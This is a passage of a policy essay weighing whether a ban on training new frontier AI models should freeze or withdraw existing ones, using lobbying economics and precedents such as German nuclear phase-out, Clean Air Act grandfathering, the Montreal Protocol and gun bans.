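Prices are already falling. Nolan reports that cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5% of second-quarter sales. So far, growing use has more than made up for the lost revenue. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that token volume at Vercel, a software company, rose 59% in July while spending rose 37%, which implies a 14% fall in the average price per token. Use could keep growing under a freeze, since many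 businesses have barely started using AI, but customers were already complaining about their bills in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Valuations would suffer far more than revenue. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, as Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports, or about 19 times its annualised revenue of $80 billion. Suppose that a freeze held revenue at $80 billion, that the company kept a quarter of it as profit because it no longer trained new models, and that investors paid 20 times profit. The company would be worth $400 billion, and shareholders would have lost $1.1 trillion. I could be more generous to the company and

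 still get a very large fall, because most of the present price reflects growth that has yet to happen.

If Anthropic stopped training, it would also still owe most of the money it has committed to computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 70% of the company's $630 billion in computing contracts is non-cancellable, so it would owe that money whether or not it had a lawful use for the chips. If half of its third-quarter computing bill went on training and research, cutting that spending would have turned its loss into a profit of about $4.4 billion, but the contracts would limit how much it could save. Anthropic could try to resell the capacity, or argue in court that the ban had released it from the contracts. It would also have an urgent reason to ask Congress for compensation or repeal.

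### Using only older models

Some people who favour a pause wonder whether they should apply a freeze to their own use of AI. In an Effective Altruism Forum post that had received no replies, a user called Jacob1 described finding ChatGPT useful for research but not wanting to create demand for more advanced models, and asked whether sticking to older ones would help.

Azhar's figure gives the idea some support. If most revenue comes from recent models, customers reward developers for releasing them, and a customer who stays with an old model withholds that reward. If enough customers did this, developers would earn less from each launch and investors would have less reason to fund the next one.

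A developer can spend what it earns from an old model on training a new one. Sales of older models also help persuade investors that AI makes money. Since developers retire most models after a year or so, customers who stay with an old model soon have to upgrade or leave. Running an old open-weight model on one's own computer would avoid these problems, because its developer would receive nothing.

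A legal freeze would completely remove the reward for developing new models, which no boycott could do. But customers would still be paying for existing models, and the money would go to the companies with the most to gain from repeal.

### What repeal would be worth

The value of a lobbying campaign to a company is the rise it causes in the chance of repeal, multiplied by what the company would gain from repeal:

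value of lobbying = rise in chance of repeal × (profit after repeal − profit under the ban)

The figures below are invented. Each profit figure is the total for all future years, and lobbying is assumed to raise the chance of repeal by five percentage points.

| | Freeze | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after repeal | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Profit if the ban stays | $60 billion | $0 |
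| Gain from repeal | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Value of a five-point rise | $2 billion | $5 billion |

On these figures, lobbying is two and a half times as valuable to a company under withdrawal as under a freeze. Even under a freeze, it is worth $2 billion, about eleven times the $180 million that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 elections. In either case, a company would have good reason to spend far more than the whole industry does now.

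Withdrawing existing models is supposed to limit a developer's lobbying by cutting off its income. That would work slowly against Anthropic, which had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then sold $79 billion of shares. All outside groups together spent $3.69 billion on the 2026 House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. Anthropic's existing funds and the proceeds of the share sale would cover that 57 times over. Its computing contracts would use up the money faster than lobbying would. If it had to honour them with no sales, the money would last a little over two years.

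Income matters more over a longer period. Suppose a frozen industry's lobbying adds five percentage points to the chance of repeal each year. Over ten years, the chance that the ban falls is about 40%. If a withdrawn industry lobbies twice as effectively but runs out of money after two years, the chance is 19%. With these numbers, withdrawal protects the ban better, even though it gives developers a stronger incentive to fight it. But nobody has measured how much lobbying would change the chance of repeal, and a different guess could reverse the result. If the withdrawn industry were four times as effective for those two years, the chance of repeal would be 36%, nearly as high as under a freeze.

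The formula also assumes that a company cares only about profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit, and its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders could decline to campaign against a ban they thought was right. Outside shareholders couldn't easily overrule them, but could lobby against the ban themselves.

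### Why some developers might defend a freeze

A freeze might also turn some developers into supporters of the ban. If the law stops newcomers from training a competitive model, it protects the companies that already have one from new rivals. Those companies can also stop spending on their next model without fear that someone else will release a better one first.

Suppose the freeze guaranteed a company $60 billion in profit, and repeal would reduce that to $50 billion by bringing in competitors. A five-percentage-point rise in the chance of repeal would cost the company $500 million in expected profit, so it would lobby to keep the ban. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against Sunday liquor sales that suited both the churches and the illegal sellers.

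The company with the best model when the freeze began would have the most to protect. Companies further behind would want permission to catch up, and start-ups would want the law repealed. A freeze would therefore probably divide the industry, while a withdrawal would give the leading developers a shared grievance. Some businesses would support a withdrawal, such as those that sell conventional software or weaker models that the law still permits.

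Developers have sometimes asked for rules. In May 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead, its CEO, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, when competition was much stronger, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a law on safety disclosure, in September 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI #168* (May 2026), described OpenAI's endorsement of the Kids Online Safety Act and a state bill, SB 315, as helpful and cooperative.

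These cases support a modest version of the argument: large developers will back rules they can easily comply with. None of the rules would have stopped a developer from making its next model, and no leading American developer seems to have asked for a permanent freeze. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together, though the company did delay one training run on its own in November. He also reads the prospectus as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic would probably lose to rivals if the plan failed. A freeze that bound those rivals would remove much of the worry about losing to them, but it would also end the plan.

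At first, Anthropic would almost certainly gain more from repeal of the ban than from its protection against new competitors, because the company has promised to buy computing power for a business several times its present size. That could change after ten years, when the contracts had shrunk, the original investors had taken their losses and the managers were running a steady, protected business. If so, developers allowed to keep selling their existing models would be most dangerous to the ban in its first few years, when even developers forced to withdraw theirs would still have money to lobby.

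### Cloud companies, chipmakers, investors and customers

Cloud companies would be powerful allies for developers in a campaign for repeal. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Under a freeze, cloud companies would keep the income from running existing models but lose much of the growth they are building for. A withdrawal would also end that income and leave them with half-empty data centres to fill.

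Chipmakers would suffer badly under either rule. A freeze would limit their sales to replacements and whatever growth the law allowed, while a withdrawal would put a large stock of unwanted chips up for sale and leave little demand for new ones. Their incentive to lobby might therefore differ less between the two rules than a developer's would.

If every frontier model were withdrawn, the companies with the largest lobbying budgets could still pay for lobbying with revenue from advertising and software. This seriously weakens the case for withdrawal as a way to silence the opposition. Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying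 as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company.

Investors would want repeal whether existing models were frozen or withdrawn, because either rule would destroy most of the value of their investment. Members of the public have been among these investors since the November share sale, and politicians may find it harder to ignore constituents whose savings have fallen than a venture capital firm.

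Under a freeze, customers would keep their tools, and few would campaign for a better model they had never tried. A withdrawal would anger them immediately, as the June order angered security experts and the removal of GPT-4o angered its users. Anthropic alone has about 40 million smaller customers. Customers' anger might worry lawmakers more than a lobbyist's visit, and developers would not have to pay for it. It would presumably fade as people found substitutes, so a withdrawal would be at greatest political risk in the first months.

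### What the industry has spent so far, and what it got

AI developers' spending on federal lobbying is growing fast from a low base. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million between them in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes another jump in the third quarter, as the prospect of regulation grew. These sums are tiny for such companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about two cents on federal lobbying for every $100 of revenue.

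The wider industry spends more on lobbying. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter from 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations, though much of that concerned subjects other than AI rules.

Election spending is much larger. A super PAC can raise unlimited money to support or attack candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. Leading the Future, the best-known one in AI, started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates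 who favour AI regulation.

The $180 million total comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) and includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents. The combined figure shows how much the industry can raise, but obscures that companies were paying for opposite results. It equals about 5% of what outside groups spent on all House and Senate races.

The November election results were poor for opponents of AI regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But candidates lose for many reasons, and lawmakers who kept their seats may still vote more cautiously to avoid being targeted next.

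The industry's record on legislation is also mixed. Several large technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly opposed the moratorium. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which gave the companies part of what they wanted. Campaign Legal Center compares the AI donors with the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections and got a favourable law on stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the dollar) in 2025. The crypto companies also had a sympathetic president, so their success can't all be due to money.

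This record is good evidence that AI companies will spend money to shape the rules that govern them, and that they can afford to spend much more, but it is weak evidence that the money would be enough to get a ban repealed. All the fights so far have been over disclosure, liability and the powers of states, and voters may react very differently to a campaign to bring back something their government has outlawed as a threat to humanity. Any estimate of how hard or how long the industry would fight a freeze is still conjecture.

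### Reducing the reward for repeal

Lawmakers who wanted a freeze could try to weaken the opposition by taxing the profits from permitted models. In the example above, a 50% tax would cut a frozen company's profit from $60 billion to $30 billion and leave it less to spend on politics. But if the tax ended with the ban, the company would gain $70 billion from repeal instead of $40 billion, and a five-percentage-point rise in the chance of repeal would be worth $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

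A tax on models released after repeal would work better in theory. At 40%, it would reduce the company's profit after repeal to $60 billion, the same as under the freeze, so the company would gain nothing from repeal. But a legislature willing to repeal the ban could repeal the tax on the same day. A treaty would be harder to undo, because companies would have to persuade more than one government, and a country that withdrew on its own might lose its supply of chips.

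## What earlier bans show about sparing products already in use

Governments have often banned new versions of a product while letting people keep using the old ones. Some of those bans lasted and others failed, and in a few cases historians and economists have worked out why. German reactors, old American coal plants, ozone-destroying chemicals and guns are imperfect matches for AI, but they show how owners of a spared product try to change or get around the rule when they have decades to do it.

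### German nuclear power

In 1998 German voters elected a coalition of Social Democrats, who had traditionally backed the power industry, and Greens, who wanted to close the country's reactors. The government and the power companies agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power slowly, and the agreement became law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and let existing ones run for an average of 32 years from the day they started. The companies had asked for 40 years and the Greens for fewer than 20, according to *Destabilisation of the German Electricity Industry* (Kungl and Geels, 2016), so the compromise favoured the companies. Anti-nuclear groups worried that a later government would cancel the closures before they happened.

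The law turned those 32 years into a quota of electricity for each reactor, so a reactor that ran less could stay open longer. Before the 2009 election, critics accused the companies of running their oldest reactors less to keep them open until a friendlier government took office.

Meanwhile the reactors became more valuable. Electricity prices rose after 2005, partly because power companies passed on the price of European carbon permits, most of which they had received free. Nuclear plants don't burn fossil fuels, so their owners collected the higher price at no extra cost. One manager at RWE, a large operator, remembered the start of carbon trading as the beginning of a "golden era".

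The companies lobbied harder after the 2005 election, arguing that Germany needed nuclear power to reach its climate targets cheaply. They failed at first because the Social Democrats were still in government. In 2009 Angela Merkel, the conservative chancellor, formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats, and both partners wanted to keep the reactors running longer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that nuclear power had hardly figured in the campaign, so voters had given them little mandate either way. It also reported that the government planned to settle the details with the companies.

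By the following summer the coalition was arguing over how long the extension should be and what the owners should pay for it (Antas 2010, *The German energy sector*). In August the heads of the four operators signed full-page newspaper advertisements calling for longer reactor lives. Under the deal reached on 5 September, reactors would run for an average of 12 more years. In return, the companies would pay a nuclear fuel tax of €2.3 billion a year until 2016, then contribute to renewable energy. Energy Daily reported on a leaked memo that promised terms that would make the deal hard for an anti-nuclear government to reverse.

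The operators clearly influenced the 2010 change, since they negotiated its terms. But four years of heavier lobbying had achieved nothing until the government changed, and the parties that then took power already favoured an extension. Lobbying probably had more effect on the extension's length and price than on whether it happened.

Merkel's own coalition, not an anti-nuclear government, reversed it after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. The coalition shut Germany's eight oldest reactors at once and set a deadline of 2022 for the other nine. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

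Kungl points out in *The Incumbent German Power Companies in a Changing Environment* that Germany's ban on building new reactors stayed in force while the closing dates for existing ones moved back and forth. This is encouraging for supporters of an AI freeze, which is mainly meant to stop new models. But the reactor ban was easy to keep because German power companies were planning new coal and gas plants in those years and seem to have had little interest in new reactors, whereas AI developers have staked nearly everything on their next models.

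### Old coal plants under the Clean Air Act

The American Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new power plants and left existing ones mostly to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process that in practice made new coal plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners modified them. Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering.

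Congress expected the old coal plants to close soon because lawmakers thought a plant lasted about 30 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers that were running in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather’s boiler*.

The exemption itself was one reason. In *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), a debate among environmental lawyers and former officials, Richard Revesz explains that a scrubber could add more than $100 million to the cost of a new plant. Owners who kept old plants running avoided that cost and could undercut competitors who paid it. The exemption became so valuable that owners had good reason to spend heavily on protecting and widening it.

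Old plants might have lasted anyway, because people often underestimate how long machinery will last. To separate the two explanations, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compares exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in state rules on sulphur. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running after twenty years, compared with 44% without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

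The extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year by their estimate. Their 2022 draft had put the figure at up to $65 billion, so the amount of damage is much less certain than the delay in retirement. But the old plants were dirtier. In 2010, units that had started up by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels and 75% of the sulphur dioxide, according to *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

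Other rules still applied to some old plants. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* finds that in areas which failed the national air standards, plants built before 1963 lost a fifth of their productivity, and that electricity production shifted away from older plants. The 2022 draft also finds that the exemption made less difference where states had their own strict sulphur rules. An AI freeze could similarly exempt old models from the ban on training but hold them to tightening rules on filters and monitoring, so that their owners gain less from keeping them in service.

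### When a repaired plant becomes a new one

Owners had to repair their old plants, and enough repairs can turn an old plant into a nearly new one. The act therefore treated "any physical change" that increased emissions as a modification, which brought the plant under the rules for new ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted routine maintenance but for decades did not define it precisely, so officials looked at the nature, purpose, frequency and cost of each job to decide whether it qualified.

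Owners decided for themselves whether they needed a permit, and often nobody checked. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2012) reports that the EPA alleged violations at 467 of the 831 generating units it investigated. Not all of these allegations were proven, since courts sometimes disagreed with the agency, but the owners of 263 units agreed in settlements to spend about $12.8 billion on pollution controls.

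In 2003 the EPA tried to replace this judgement with a fixed limit. An owner could replace parts worth up to 20% of a unit without review if the new parts did the same job and the unit's basic design stayed the same. The agency's own enforcement staff thought the limit should be no higher than 0.75%. For a large plant worth $800 million, a 20% limit would allow a $160 million project, while a 0.75% limit would allow only $6 million.

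The EPA Office of Inspector General found little basis for the higher figure. Its report, *New Source Review Rule Change Harms EPA's Ability to Enforce* (2004), cites an estimate by enforcement officials that only five small companies, among all those accused of past violations, would still be breaking the law under the new rule. Three companies already in court argued that the cases against them should be ended or narrowed. Another left settlement talks soon after the rule became public, though the agency had also just lost a similar case. The agency's leaders called the findings misleading in EPA's *Inspector General's Report on New Source Review (NSR) Rule Change* (2004) and said they would keep bringing cases.

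Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the industry, blames lobbying for the change. It says industry representatives sat on President Bush's energy transition team and had extensive access to Vice President Cheney's energy task force, which in 2001 recommended a review of the rules behind the lawsuits. Access doesn't prove influence, but the change gave the companies much of what they would have asked for.

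The D.C. Circuit suspended the administration's looser rule before it took effect and struck it down in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges reasoned that Congress meant the word "any" literally when it wrote "any physical change" in the statute.

The argument has continued since. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed letting coal plants make efficiency upgrades without the review, according to Legal Planet's *EPA’s Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms* (2019). The newest dispute over the permits is about AI. Guillén (2026), in *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants*, reports a proposal to let developers build non-emitting parts of a site before they have a permit.

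A freeze on AI would face the same problem with retrained models. MIRI's draft treaty improves on the Clean Air Act in one way by setting a numerical limit, which for DeepSeek-V3 falls between the two percentages that the EPA fought over. But without a lifetime limit, a developer could rebuild a model in stages, much as a plant owner could replace a boiler one part at a time. The coal cases also suggest that developers shouldn't decide whether a change counts as a repair, and that the limit should be written into the law, where a sympathetic regulator can't raise it.

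### Could Congress have done better?

Two speakers in *Grandfathering Coal* defend the exemption, at least in part. William Bumpers, a lawyer who has represented coal plants, says making every large polluter in America install controls in 1970 would have been politically impossible. He says it would also have been wasteful, because many plants weren't causing local air to violate the standards. William Rosenberg, who ran the EPA's air office under the first President Bush, thinks the act has worked very well except on carbon dioxide.

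Jack Lienke, who wrote a book on the subject with Revesz, replies that the Clean Water Act, which Congress passed only two years later, did cover existing polluters. They had to meet a fairly lenient standard at first and a much stricter one about seven years afterwards. Revesz suggests that Congress could also have exempted each old plant only for the working life it had left in 1970. Either approach would have spared owners a sudden cost without giving them a permanent advantage.

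It's hard to know whether Congress would have passed either version. If the act couldn't have passed without the exemption, the exemption was probably worth accepting, since the alternative was no limit on new plants. A supporter of an AI ban might accept a freeze for the same reason and still insist on an end date.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the coolant in most of the world's refrigerators and air conditioners when scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century. Later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. The treaty controlled production and trade, but people could keep the refrigerators they had.

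*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of world production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The largest producer, the American company DuPont, opposed controls for years. It led the industry's resistance in the early 1980s, according to Smith (1998), and said publicly that the science did not support a reduction. In a 1986 statement, DuPont said there had seemed to be time to wait for more research because ozone loss would happen slowly, if at all.

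DuPont then changed sides, and between 1986 and 1988 it lobbied for a binding treaty and for deeper cuts than governments had first planned. It still planned to keep selling CFCs, which brought in $600 million a year. Early in March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later the company announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs altogether, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

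DuPont attributed its change of position on CFCs to the science. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (Glas), one of its executives says the company's position had evolved with the best available evidence, and a major scientific review had appeared that same month. *There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe) puts more weight on profit. CFCs were making less money, American regulation looked likely, and an international phase-out would create a market for newer chemicals that only a few companies could make. DuPont had already been preparing. According to Dialogue Earth, the company patented a process for the leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 related patents around the time of the treaty. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can much more easily accept evidence against its product when it has a replacement ready.

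DuPont gave up an old product because it could sell a new one. Under a ban on superintelligence, developers would instead keep the old product and give up the new one. The nearest thing to DuPont's substitutes would be narrow systems that the law still allowed, such as those for drug design or weather forecasting. A company with a strong lead in those might support a ban. But a weather model can't replace a general assistant, whereas refrigerators worked about as well with the new coolant.

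#### Exemptions and smuggling

The treaty allowed some production for essential uses after the deadline. A use qualified only if it had no feasible alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. The main essential use was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug. Governments had to apply for specific quantities, and the exemptions shrank as companies developed other inhalers. A few CFC inhalers remained on sale in the United States until the end of 2013. The phase-out was slow, but the exemptions never became a general loophole, partly because manufacturers of new inhalers stood to gain from the removal of the old ones.

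The equipment that the treaty spared also created a black market. Millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and after new production stopped, drivers who needed a refill faced high prices for the remaining legal stock. Smugglers brought in cheaper supplies, notably through Miami. The trade faded as the old cars were scrapped. Frozen AI models could create a similar demand for illegal upgrades among companies that had built their business around them, and that demand might not fade in the same way, because models don't wear out.

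A more serious violation came later, when factories in eastern China began making a banned CFC for insulating foam around 2013. Scientists detected it by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, and emissions fell again after they published their findings and the Chinese government cracked down. Inspectors of an AI ban would not have this method, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere that other countries could measure.

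Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 text a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and argues that later revisions made it effective, with help from the industries that used CFCs as well as those that made them. CFCs were the only spared product whose rule became steadily stricter, and this happened as replacements were getting better and cheaper.

### Guns in the United States and Australia

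Guns offer the closest thing to a direct comparison, because one country froze its stock and another bought part of it back.

In May 1986 Congress banned American civilians from owning machine guns not lawfully registered by May 19. Owners could keep registered guns and sell them to other approved buyers. The House had passed the ban in April, and manufacturers used the weeks before it became law to register as many guns as they could. Roughly 175,000 can still be sold to civilians. With no new supply, a rifle that cost perhaps a thousand dollars in 1986 now sells for tens of thousands.

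This freeze has held for forty years. Gun groups dislike it, but nobody has come close to repealing it. One reason may be that few people have a strong interest in repeal. Civilian machine guns earn no regular income for a manufacturer, and present owners would lose a lot of money if new guns came on the market. Federal registration also helped, because the government had required owners to register machine guns since 1934 and so already had a list to freeze. People have very rarely used a registered machine gun in a crime.

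The trouble came from modified guns outside the register. A small illegal part, often called a switch, turns a semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun. Federal agents recovered 814 conversion devices between 2012 and 2016 and 5,454 in the next five years. Manufacturers also sold bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to let it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The government banned them after a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a rifle with a bump stock did not meet the legal definition of a machine gun. The number of registered guns stayed fixed while cheap additions gave other guns much the same ability. Scaffolding could similarly give AI models just below a legal limit much the same ability as models above it.

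Australia's ban, by contrast, covered guns that people already owned. Within two weeks of a gunman killing 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns, and to buy them from their owners. Over roughly a year they collected about 650,000 guns for around A$300 million, or less than A$500 each. A small, temporary rise in the income tax levy for health care paid for the buyback.

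Nobody knows how many banned guns stayed hidden in Australia, because several states had never kept a full register of rifles and shotguns, and estimates of compliance vary widely. Australia therefore withdrew guns that it couldn't count. The American government chose to spare its legal machine guns, although it could have traced most of them. Hosted AI models are like the American guns because a government can find out who serves them. Open-weight models are more like the Australian guns, except that an owner who hands in a copy may have made another.

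The Australian ban has mostly held too, but withdrawing one class of gun did not end demand for the most powerful guns that were still legal. Importers brought in guns that fell just within the rules, most famously a fast lever-action shotgun, which governments restricted in 2016. The number of permitted guns kept growing, and by late 2025 Australians owned more than four million, more than at the time of Port Arthur. In December 2025, after gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach, the government announced another buyback.

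Guns last for generations with a little care, so neither country could wait for them to wear out, as Congress tried to do with coal plants. A model's weights last even longer, but the chips that run them wear out sooner. If the law also limits new chips, existing models will eventually have nothing to run on, while guns spared by the machine-gun freeze can stay in use for generations.

### Paying for what a ban takes away

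Australia's constitution requires the federal government to pay fairly for property it acquires, so it had to pay owners in the buyback. Germany closed its reactors before settling compensation, and the dispute lasted ten years. In 2016 the constitutional court upheld the phaseout but found that the companies were owed compensation for electricity they had been promised the right to sell, and for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. In 2018 parliament passed a law offering up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, but the court rejected that law in 2020.

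The two sides settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion.

| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

The payments to EnBW and E.ON were for investments they had made after the extension, according to Greentech Media. The extension lasted only months, but taxpayers were still paying for it a decade later. The companies also got back the nuclear fuel tax, more than €6 billion, after the court ruled in 2017 that the federal government had lacked the power to impose it. The closures went ahead on schedule. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* quotes the ministries as saying the settlement had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out".

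The German state owed money largely because it had promised reactor owners a definite amount of future production from each plant. If an AI freeze law let developers sell existing models for ten years, and the government withdrew one after three, its developer would have a similar claim. A permission that the government could end at any time on safety grounds would cost less to revoke, but investors would value the company less from the start.

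American courts can be much less generous. When the government banned bump stocks, owners had to destroy or surrender them without payment, and federal courts rejected their claims for compensation. The Supreme Court later struck down the ban, which meant that those owners had given up lawful property. A bump stock is easy to buy again, but a developer that deleted a model's weights under a rule later struck down would have to train the model from scratch. This is a strong practical reason to store the weights at least until any court challenges are over.

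Compensation for AI developers would also be much larger. In the rough example earlier, a frozen Anthropic was worth $400 billion, about 140 times the German settlement. No government is likely to pay that. A government could follow the German court and pay only for specific losses, such as money spent on equipment after the government had encouraged the spending. Even that might come to tens of billions of dollars if it included the developers' computing contracts. The prospect of such a bill gives lawmakers a reason to freeze models rather than withdraw them. It also gives developers a reason to sign more contracts before any ban.

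### Did sparing old products undo the rules?

| Case | What stayed in use | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| German reactors | Existing plants, for 32 years on average | Loosened in 2010, tightened in 2011, completed in 2023 |
| US coal plants | Plants built before the rules, with no end date | Decades of disputes over upgrades |
| CFCs | Existing equipment | Tightened several times |
| US machine guns | Guns registered by May 1986 | Held, but people converted other guns |
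| Australian guns | Types that the ban did not cover | Mostly held, while the number of other guns grew |

Coal is the best evidence that sparing a product can weaken a ban. The exemption for old plants made them more valuable, which kept them open longer and gave their owners a reason to defend it. It had no end date, and for a long time there was no cheap alternative to coal. Many of the plants eventually closed, partly because of new pollution rules and partly because natural gas had become cheap. In 2016 Bumpers expected about 100 of the country's 330 gigawatts of coal power to be gone by 2025.

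Germany is weaker evidence. The owners of the spared reactors did push for longer lives, but they got an extension in 2010 because the government had changed, and lost it after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The long deadline mattered mostly because it left time for politics to change. If the 2002 law had closed the reactors within five years, there would have been little left to extend in 2010. The reversal after Fukushima shows that a shock can also tighten a rule. *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider, 2025) likewise treats that decision as a key shift in policy.

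The rules on CFCs and machine guns show that a government can spare existing products without losing control of the rule. The biggest CFC producer expected to earn more from the replacement, and hardly anyone earned a regular income from the old machine guns. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, because a few rich companies earn money from existing models every day, as the power companies did from their plants, and the product they most want to sell next is the one the ban would forbid. On these points, an AI freeze with no end date looks most like the Clean Air Act. The Washington Naval Treaty, which let navies keep their best battleships, is another warning, since it lasted only until one of the powers wanted to leave.

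Withdrawal has fewer precedents. Australia's buyback is the only clear example here of a government quickly taking a popular product from its users, and it followed a massacre that had shocked the whole country. The guns were also cheap, and most Australians didn't own one. If a government tried the same with AI models without such a disaster, the ban itself might be repealed after the next election.

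Five rules in four industries are limited evidence, particularly because people remember these cases for their dramatic outcomes. Building codes normally spare existing houses, and hardly anyone writes about the lobbying that followed. If many exemptions like that have worked without trouble, the coal plants make sparing existing products look more dangerous than it usually is. No one can know, either, whether the Clean Air Act would have passed in 1970 without the exemption.

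AI also differs from all of these products in that a model left in service can do some of the research the ban forbids. A coal plant from 1965 could keep a new one off the market, but it couldn't help design one, and a registered machine gun doesn't make the next gun easier to invent. The record of earlier bans is therefore too optimistic a guide for AI, since a spared model could undermine the ban even if its owner never lobbied against it.
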